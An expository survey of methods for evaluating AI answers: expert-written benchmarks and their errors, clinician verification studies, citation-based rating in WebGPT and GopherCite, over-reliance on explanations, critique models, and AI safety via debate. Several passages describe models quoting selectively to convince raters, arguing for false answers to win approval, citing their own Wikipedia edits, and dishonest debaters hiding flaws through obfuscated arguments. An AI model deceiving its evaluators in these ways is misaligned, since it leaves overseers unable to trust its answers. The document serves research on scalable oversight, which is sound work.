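Newer tests try to fix some of these weaknesses. For *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's follow-up based on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, three or more physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases. *ClinConsensus* has 30 criteria for every case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten, so a reply cannot score points for a few easy items while missing most of what matters. *LifeSciBench* extends the approach to life science research, with specialists writing the tasks and rubrics and others reviewing them over several rounds.

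### Errors in the experts' own answers

Using experts' answers as a standard assumes those answers are right. GPQA's experts disagreed with its official answers fairly often, and audits of two later tests found the same problem on a larger scale.

Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using both its own agent and independent specialists (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points, according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes the audit at length. Ríos adds that the literature supported about half of the answers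 and that the rest depended on interpretation.

One disputed question is how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. But as FutureHouse and an outside expert read the pharmacy standard, the one-hour limit applies to vials, and staff should use an ampule immediately. Here a specialist seems to have made the same mistake as in the lodger example, applying a real rule to a case it does not cover.

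The way the organisers chose questions probably made such errors more common. Question writers had to show that leading models got their questions wrong, but reviewers did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. If 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones, then of every 100 submissions, the test keeps 19 sound questions and nearly all five faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. About a fifth of the remaining questions are then faulty. If the models correctly answer 90% of the sound questions, the share rises to about a third. These figures are invented, but with any filter of this kind, the share of questions containing experts' mistakes rises as models improve.

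The 29% figure is open to dispute. FutureHouse makes tools for this kind of checking, and finding no support for an answer in the literature doesn't prove the answer wrong. Humanity's Last Exam reports a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single expert's dissent was enough to count a question as disputed, a rule the paper describes as close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between the two estimates may therefore come from how many experts have to object before an answer counts as wrong.

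Answers are easier to settle in mathematics than in law or medicine, but experts make mistakes there too, even when they have time to prepare. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level, that mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* announced in June that a new version addressed errors in 42%. The changelog lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

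A wrong reference answer in a test lowers the score of a model that answers correctly. It does more harm in training, where it rewards the model for repeating the expert's mistake. AI-assisted review may help catch such errors, since in the FrontierMath correction it apparently pointed mathematicians to errors that their own vetting had missed.

### Experts who read AI-written text

Writing a question and checking a fluent answer are different tasks, and some evidence suggests that physicians find checking hard. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study published that September in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations (fabricated or false statements) in medical information written by GPT-4o. The clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo, a physician,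 cautions that the encounters were simulated and that the result may not apply to experienced doctors.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 qualified doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

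| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, the loss on the three altered cases was probably greater. The doctors still reached the right leading diagnosis about three-quarters of the time. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. They were also diagnosing patients under time pressure, and a developer who hires a doctor only to look for errors may get better results.

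Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, found more critical reading in a small study of that kind. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts' agreement ratings separated altered scores from sound ones with an AUC of 0.77, meaning a randomly chosen altered score would receive less agreement than a randomly chosen sound one about 77% of the time. On the unaltered items, AI assistance made the experts' own scores more accurate. However, the researchers told the experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, and excluded errors that needed knowledge from outside the video. The study therefore shows that experts can stay alert, but is less informative about whether they would notice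 a false but plausible medical claim.

Trained evaluators can still catch errors that non-experts would miss. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 AI replies in African primary care, in which evaluators marked 3.4% as containing fabricated or clinically inaccurate content. In one kind of error, the model treated a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal without accounting for the patient's location in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. A non-expert could easily look up the normal range and approve that warning.

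Ashoo divides verification into three checks: that the sources exist and contain what the answer attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them properly, and that the conclusion follows and suits the patient. An expert's advantage over a careful outsider should be greatest in the last two, which are also the slowest. Ashoo asks how much time the AI saves if the physician has to repeat its reasoning to check it.

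### Checking a sample

Even experts who never erred could read only a small part of what models write. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47%, so they had to read about 68 sentences for each hallucination they found. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. That October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from one of its models. If each took a week to check, one specialist would need about 15 years to check them all. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can verify, which should shorten the work considerably, but a computer can't verify advice about a deposit in this way.

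Experts don't need to check every answer. They can check a random sample of a few hundred, and the developer can use their judgements to measure how well a cheaper method works and correct its estimate of the error rate across millions of answers. Suppose an automated checker flags 70% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones in the sample. If it then flags 22% of all answers, the developer can infer that about 20% are false, because 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.22.

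The developer still wouldn't know which answers are false. Of every 100 answers, the checker flags 14 false ones and eight true ones, and misses six false ones. That may be acceptable for reporting a model's error rate, but training requires a score for each reply. Comparing a cheap method with expert labels can also show that the method is much worse than it looks. When Malaviya and colleagues compared an automated fact-checker with their experts, its F1 score was 0.915 for true claims and only 0.119 for false ones. Its overall score was still 0.844 because most of the claims were true.

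Sampling also depends on the experts recognising errors. If they read 300 randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers contain an error that these experts would notice. The limit on the true error rate rises to about 2% if they notice only half of all errors, and to about 6% if they notice 15.8%, as the junior clinicians did. Reading more answers does not increase the share of errors they notice. The sample must also resemble the answers that the model will give later, which further training can change.

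In the long run, the approach needs experts who know more than the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI claims, based on its own test of its own model, that GPT-5.4 beats physicians on HealthBench Professional even when the physicians have unlimited time and web access. This result does not make the physicians' rubrics worthless, because several doctors who correct one another over three rounds may produce a better standard than any of them could meet alone.

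## The case for showing evaluators the sources

Another proposal is to have non-expert evaluators check whether a source passage supports each claim. This often takes only careful reading, whereas judging whether the claim is true can take years of training. For example, if a chatbot has to attach a passage to each claim about a lodger's deposit, an evaluator who knows no law can compare the two and mark down claims that don't match.

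*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) describes a model that OpenAI trained on judgements of this second kind. The paper argues that the second question is easier to answer and to write clear instructions for, so evaluators should also agree with one another more often.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. At each step it chose a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quotation with the title and domain name of its page. When the model stopped browsing, it answered the question using the saved quotations.

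The researchers first trained WebGPT to imitate about 6,000 recorded sessions in which people had answered questions with the same browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on them. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

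Raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers. In the full procedure, they judged how trustworthy the references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then chose the better answer overall. Nakano and colleagues didn't require the raters to do any research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Most raters had a university degree, and the researchers had checked their work in a paid trial, but two raters still agreed only 73% of the time. For most of the project, the detailed steps were optional in nine comparisons out of ten, and only the overall choice went into training.

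People preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human browser users 56% of the time. A new group of contractors, who saw WebGPT's answers without the references, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes stricter rules for GopherCite, a model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GopherCite passed the user's question unchanged to Google Search, read long stretches of the resulting pages, and gave an answer with a single quotation. The software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so the model could not invent one.

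Raters marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation supported it. To count as support, the quotation had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true without further information. Raters who knew that an answer was false were supposed to mark it as unsupported. GopherCite's best answers met both standards for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. Answers and passages that human annotators had selected for the short questions met both standards 83.5% of the time.

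The reward model's scores could also be used to make GopherCite say "I don't know". When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the share of good answers among the rest rose to about 90% for the short questions and 80% for the explanations. Judgements of support can therefore help determine which questions a model should decline, at least when an answer counts as good if its source supports it.

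### Three questions about a citation

A reader can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is right and complete. Suppose the chatbot backs up its six-year time limit with a link to a tenants' guide. The link opens the guide, so the source exists. The guide states that a tenant has six years to bring a claim, so it appears to support the answer. But to judge whether the answer is right, the evaluator would have to know that parliament cut the limit in 2022, or at least suspect that the guide is out of date.

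The guide also supports the answer less than it appears to, because it is about tenants while the answer just says "you". An evaluator who doesn't know that lodgers are treated differently will miss the mismatch. A link to the current statute would have been much more useful, because the evaluator would have seen "two years" and rejected the claim within a minute. The right source can help a non-expert a lot, but in most systems the model being evaluated chooses the source.

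GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, the test set built around popular misconceptions, show how far support and truth can diverge. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers with an answer key, they found only 22.4% to be true. Even if every true answer was among the supported ones, at least 62% of the supported answers were false:

> (59.3 − 22.4) / 59.3 ≈ 0.62

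When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest they could tell that such answers weren't true, so more attention to these cases might narrow the gap. Menick and colleagues also see a deeper problem, which is that no web page says Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that has to quote something has no true statement to quote. By contrast, GopherCite correctly answered what percentage of the brain people use, because articles have debunked the myth that it is 10%.

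TruthfulQA is deliberately difficult, so a typical set of questions would produce fewer answers of this kind. WebGPT also did better on it, with 75% of answers true and 54% both true and informative. Its raters were told to consider whether a source was trustworthy, whereas GopherCite relied on whatever pages Google returned. That may explain some of the difference, although the underlying models also differed. WebGPT still sometimes used poor sources, and one of its answers was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

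### How current systems attach citations

Developers now build citations into their products. When an OpenAI model searches the web, its response includes the title and URL of each cited page and shows which part of the answer the page is meant to support. xAI attaches similar data to answers from its model, Grok.

Anthropic's citation feature splits the documents a user supplies into sentences, and Anthropic's model, Claude, can cite one sentence or several in a row. Anthropic says that Claude receives these sentences together with the question, and that the feature will not cite a document or location the user did not supply. Evaluators therefore have little need to check whether a cited source exists.

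These designs leave the evaluator with different amounts of work. A pointer to a sentence leads directly to the relevant passage. A web address attached to a position in the answer identifies the claim, but the evaluator still has to find the passage on a page that could be long. With either design, the passage may not support the claim.

In the Halluhard test, even the best configuration cited real sources that didn't support its claims much more often than it cited sources that didn't exist. Checking an answer against its source would also miss any error the answer repeats from that source. So current systems mostly leave open the questions that take more effort or knowledge to answer than whether a source exists.

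Nakano and colleagues worried that citations would make answers look more authoritative and lead people to rely on the answers too much. Researchers can test whether evaluators use sources to catch errors or are merely reassured by them.

### Passages against explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. The researchers chose 200 claims, half true and half false, that each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify. Each participant judged 20 claims with no time limit.

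The participants were in five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Another saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant to each claim, about 1,900 words. The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. A third group saw a verdict and a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote after reading the same paragraphs. A fourth saw two explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Si and colleagues call this pair a contrastive explanation. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

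ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The researchers compared all five groups on the claims where it was right and on those where it was wrong:

| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
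| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all the claims, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time and people who read passages were right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Checking a claim took about one minute with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, less often than people with no help. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

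Somebody who accepted every one of ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, more than either the group with explanations or the group with passages. Whether passages or explanations are better therefore depends on what the evaluator is for. If the rates in the table stayed the same for a model that was right a share *p* of the time, explanations would give the higher overall accuracy whenever

> 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

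which is true when *p* is above about 70%. With a model that is right 95% of the time, readers of explanations would score about 84% and readers of passages about 78%. That would suit someone who just wants an answer. An evaluator whose job is to catch the remaining 5% of errors would still do better with the passages, catching 54% of them instead of 35%. Neither figure reaches the 70% that the guessing arithmetic required before "I don't know" could beat pure invention.

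Contrastive explanations, in which ChatGPT argues both for and against a claim, reduced over-reliance. Readers' accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right, and both changes were statistically significant. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in history for wins. The supporting explanation repeated that he ranked third, the opposing one put him fifth, and readers without the source passages had only these two explanations to go on. Readers most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. In about a quarter of cases, ChatGPT gave the same answer on both sides, so readers could go with that answer.

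Adding the passages to the single explanation raised accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong only from 35% to 43%. In their introduction, Si and colleagues describe this as a significant reduction in over-reliance, but the change was not significant in their own test (*p* = 0.15). Participants in this group took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages. They still did worse on the claims ChatGPT got wrong than people who had the passages alone, which suggests that reading a wrong verdict can interfere with reading the evidence.

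The groups were small, and each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, so the figures in the last column are rough. The model is also old. A newer one would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to catch. When readers of a single explanation did spot an error, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less often.

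### When everyone can open the evidence

A later experiment gave less cause for concern. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

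One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, based on specific parts of the evidence. Another saw an explanation of what made the system more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. The third saw text that only restated the verdict and the certainty score.

| Text alongside the verdict | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
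| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Explanations tied to the evidence did not measurably increase over-reliance. People who saw an explanation of the verdict used wrong verdicts four percentage points more often than people who saw none, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The study had a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, so the four-point difference might be chance or a modest real increase.

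The main difference between the two experiments is that Si and colleagues' readers of a single explanation could not see the passages, whereas all of Warren and colleagues' participants could open the evidence. The closest comparison in Si and colleagues' study is between people who had only the passages and people who had the passages with an explanation. But those groups differed in two ways, because only the second group also learned ChatGPT's verdict. Warren and colleagues showed everyone the verdict and varied only the explanation. The verdict may cause most of the harm, with the explanation adding little.

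The tasks differed as well. Si and colleagues made people choose between true and false, while Warren and colleagues also let them ask for more research, so doubtful readers did not have to guess. Warren's participants had two documents to read instead of ten paragraphs, and the explanations pointed to the relevant parts. Half of the verdicts they saw were wrong, compared with 22% in Si's study, which might have made them warier. The claims in Si's study also came from people who were trying to fool the reader. For these reasons, the 35.5% in one study and the 65% implied by the other do not measure the same thing.

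How the evidence is displayed also seems to matter. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They report that in earlier studies, where the evidence was behind links to outside websites, only 10–28% of people clicked the links, and about 7% for some health questions. A developer can show a paid rater the passage and require them to read it, so the low figures are more worrying for ordinary users than for training.

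Explanations made people less likely to open all of the evidence. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. Some participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic, so reading less may have been a reasonable way to save time. But nearly half of the people with explanations left some of the evidence unopened, even though it was one click away.

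The researchers had removed the sources' names and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable, so the experiment tested whether people can compare a verdict with evidence, but not whether they can tell good evidence from bad. Participants complained about the missing names and tried to guess the quality of the sources from the writing. Some trusted documents more because they contained statistics. A model trained on ratings from people like these might learn to quote pages because they contain statistics.

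### Quoting one side

A model that chooses its own sources can quote a reputable one accurately and leave out the evidence against its claim. Suppose 20 trials test a useless remedy, and each has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. If one does, a chatbot that recommends the remedy can quote it. The trial is real and supports the claim, so an evaluator who sees nothing else has no reason to object.

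GopherCite's design shows how training could encourage this. The model wrote its answer first and then added a supporting quotation. The reward model received the quotation but not the rest of the page, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers using the same material as the raters. If a sentence further down the page retracted half of the quoted claim, the score could not reflect that. The quotation also may not be the reason the model gave its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes whether people find an explanation plausible from whether it reflects how the model reached its output. GopherCite's training aimed only for plausibility.

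WebGPT collected its quotations before writing, but Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure also rewards references that convince raters, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models. They also noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. WebGPT could only search and follow links, but many current AI agents can do more. It is uncertain how often models quote selectively in practice, and evaluators who see only the chosen passages cannot easily tell.

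Evaluators could guard against errors by searching for themselves. A search for the deposit time limit might well bring up the current statute. Searching is less likely to work on harder questions, judging by the scores of GPQA's non-experts.

Another safeguard is to require several sources. If one web page in five gives the outdated time limit and the pages are independent, three pages chosen at random will all be outdated 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If all three copied the same older page, the figure is 20%. A model could also choose its sources selectively, and among 20 such pages it would have about four that agree on the outdated limit.

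In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn tested both safeguards by trying to construct false answers that would pass them. The strictest procedure required the model to provide several reputable sources and the evaluator to find one more. It still let through the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition, the paranormal ability to foresee events, exists. Dunn found apparent support in a reference dictionary, a CBC news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics. The evaluator's own search was little help, possibly because believers use the word more than sceptics do, so searching for it mostly brings up their work.

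One student made these tests by hand and recruited no raters. Dunn also used a generous rule, counting a source as supporting the claim if someone could reasonably read it that way. The tests show that the procedure can fail, but not how often. Dunn still recommends the procedure for checking current models.

Menick and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues both suggest a different safeguard, a second model that looks for evidence against the claim. For the useless remedy, it could quote the other trials. It could also help with claims that no passage can prove, such as Menick and colleagues' example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. A single counterexample would refute that claim, so it counts in the claim's favour if a capable model searches for one and fails. The method works less well for statistical claims, such as what share of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain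 a certain word, because a single example can't prove or refute them.

Si and colleagues' experiment with contrastive explanations comes closest to testing this idea. The explanations helped people catch errors but also made them doubt more of the correct answers. However, one model wrote both sides from the same ten passages, so nobody had searched for contrary evidence. Readers also could not see the passages, which left them no way to look up a fact when the two sides disagreed about it.

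## The case for having a second model argue against the first

Someone who can't find the fault in an answer may still recognise it when someone else points it out, as with the unpaid rent that the answer about the deposit ignored. A second model could read the answer and point out the fault in a comment, which researchers call a critique.

### Critique

Saunders and colleagues tested model-written critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues tested critiques of model-written code in 2024, using OpenAI's CriticGPT. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that these critiques helped people find flaws, but that critics can also invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which of these effects will be larger as models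 improve.

Invented flaws matter because most answers may be sound. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers contain an error, and that the critic finds a real flaw in 16 of them but invents one in 12 of the 80 sound answers. An evaluator who accepts every critique lets only four bad answers through, but 12 of the 28 answers they reject are sound. To do better, they have to check each critique, which is easy if it names a specific rule but much harder if it claims that a trial used the wrong statistical test.

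Elasky and colleagues measured how much a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and giving its reasons, and the weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Compared with letting the judge hear only the first model defend its solution, adding the critic raised macro-F1, the measure OpenAI used to test HealthBench's grader, by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and letting the two sides answer each other afterwards added no measurable improvement.

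The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge did much less checking once there was a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. This resembles over-reliance on the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The tasks also let a judge test an objection directly, for example by working through a case that breaks the program, whereas a false claim about a drug usually can't be tested so easily.

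### The rules of debate

A critique may itself contain a flaw, which another model could point out, and that objection could be flawed too. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this regress into a game. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a judge decides which model won. One suggested instruction to the judge is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

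Nobody assigns the debaters a side, and both may give the same answer. A debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if it leaves every other point unanswered, whereas a human debating contest would penalize it for those omissions. Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train models, which could then answer questions without debating.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and offer an informal game as early support. An honest player and a liar both see a photograph of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. They can say anything about the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain it away, perhaps as a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would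 also show green just above or below that spot. Each new lie has to fit the surrounding facts, until the dispute narrows to one pixel that the honest player can reveal. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they ran no formal trial with people.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with programs as the debaters. A small image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest player had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% of the time if the dishonest player could change its answer during the game. This is a good reason to have debaters state their answers first.

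### From a treatment to one sentence

Suppose someone asks whether tarvexine, an invented drug, prevents migraines. Alice answers that it does, because the largest trial found that it halved the number of attacks. Bob answers that nobody has shown this. He could bring up the smaller trials, the side effects or the company that paid for the research, but he picks the objection he expects to win. Attacks halved only among women under 40, one of 14 subgroups the researchers examined. Alice insists that the result covers everyone. Bob then quotes the sentence in the trial report that gives the result for all 612 participants, who had the same number of attacks with tarvexine as with a placebo.

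| What Alice and Bob disagree about | What the judge would need to settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether tarvexine prevents migraines | All the research on the drug, and the training to weigh it |
| Whether the largest trial found that it does | The 40-page report, and some statistics |
| Whether the halving applies to all patients or to one subgroup | The results section |
| Whether the report contains the sentence that Bob quotes | That sentence |

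Bob searches the 40-page report, and the judge reads only the sentence he found. If he had misquoted it, Alice could have shown the judge the real wording and won. The judge never hears about the side effects and doesn't need to, because the point about the subgroup is enough to defeat Alice's answer.

The example also shows that the judge still has to understand why a result for all the patients counts for more than a result for one subgroup. Bob might explain that a useless drug can easily show a benefit by luck in one of 14 subgroups. If Alice disputes that, the debate moves into statistics, where a non-expert may find both of them convincing. The debate succeeds only if it reaches, before the debaters run out of turns, a claim that the judge can settle.

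### What the complexity theory assumes

Irving and colleagues support debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. In the analogy, a fast program replaces the human judge. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, the program can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model proposes a solution and the program only checks it, the program can judge problems in NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku. Each further round of argument is thought to bring harder problems within reach. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, the program can judge everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

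For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million and gives a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must also be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test that one number.

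The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge applies the rules correctly and is right about the last claim. Irving and colleagues say these arguments are only analogies, and much of their paper is about how people might fall short of the program. One concern is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion matches one's beliefs. The honest debater can lose if the judge rejects a final statement that both debaters know is true.

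The judge may also not understand the point in dispute. A debate over a long proof might end at a logical step full of terms unfamiliar to the judge, and it is uncertain how well people check such steps. Irving and colleagues infer that debate works above some level of judging ability, and leave open whether people reach it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits a similar idea to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, in which debate helps only judges with a certain minimum of ability. Irving and Askell suggest improving judgements, for example by taking a majority vote of several judges, training them, or using debate only for the kinds of question that people judge well.

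### Consultancy, and why the comparison matters

Researchers test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for an assigned answer, often the wrong one. In open consultancy, the model argues for its own answer instead.

The choice can decide which procedure looks better. Suppose that questions have two possible answers, that the model knows the right one 90% of the time, and that the judge goes along with a consultant 80% of the time whether or not the consultant is right. If the researchers assign the wrong answer in half of the cases, the judge is right 50% of the time:

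> 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

In open consultancy the model argues for the truth in 90% of cases, and the judge is right 74% of the time:

> 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

If a debate left the same judge with 70% accuracy, it would beat consultancy by 20 points but lose to open consultancy by 4 points. Elasky and colleagues therefore used open consultancy as their main comparison, arguing that assigning the consultant a position can make consultancy artificially weak.

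Assigned consultancy is still useful because it shows how well a judge catches wrong answers. The judge in this example catches only 20% of them under either procedure, but the model in open consultancy is seldom wrong, so this weakness has little effect on the judge's overall accuracy. A model that has learned to win approval might also argue for false answers more often than its knowledge would suggest, making its behaviour more like assigned consultancy. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers avoids much of the difficulty.

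### When the truth takes too long to show

A judge can reach a false conclusion even if nobody lies. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simplified game in which the world is a long list of features and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each. The judge knows in advance how likely every combination of features is and updates perfectly on each one revealed, but will consider only a fixed number of them. Each debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief.

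If the answer depends on at most *N* features and each debater can reveal *N*, the best strategy is to give the true answer, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features without the other's help. With fewer turns to reveal features, this is no longer guaranteed.

Suppose a drug is safe only if it passes all ten tests. The judge starts out thinking it has a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. In fact it has passed them all, but each debater may make only two statements. Alice reveals two passes. Bob has no failure to reveal, so he stalls by revealing two facts unrelated to safety. Eight results remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the drug is safe at 0.9⁸, or 43%. "43%" therefore wins the debate, although a fully informed judge would be certain that the drug is safe.

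Irving and colleagues' rules can avoid this problem because they allow statements that cover many facts at once. Alice could claim that the drug passed all ten tests, and to refute her, Bob would have to name one that it failed. Kovařík and Carey's deliberately simple game doesn't include such summaries. But a summary is a good test of the truth only if Bob can find any mistake in it.

### Flaws that neither side can find

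The second model sometimes can't find the error in the first model's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which part is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. One debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, can both use a standard test to learn quickly that the number is not prime, so one of her claims must be false. But to find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If Alice splits the suspect range into ten parts at each of six steps and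 Bob guesses every time, he has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the false claim.

This problem also occurs outside number theory. Barnes's report describes it in actual debates, and it could easily arise in medicine too. Alice could defend a useless treatment with a chain of 200 plausible steps about receptors and enzymes. Bob may know from a large trial that the treatment doesn't work and still be unable to find the faulty step. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power.

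One approach is to make the debaters write everything out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. In the paper's example, a model drafts a legal contract and a human rater would see only a few sentences of it. The first theorem assumes that people always give the same verdict on the same question, and a later one allows their verdicts to vary at random.

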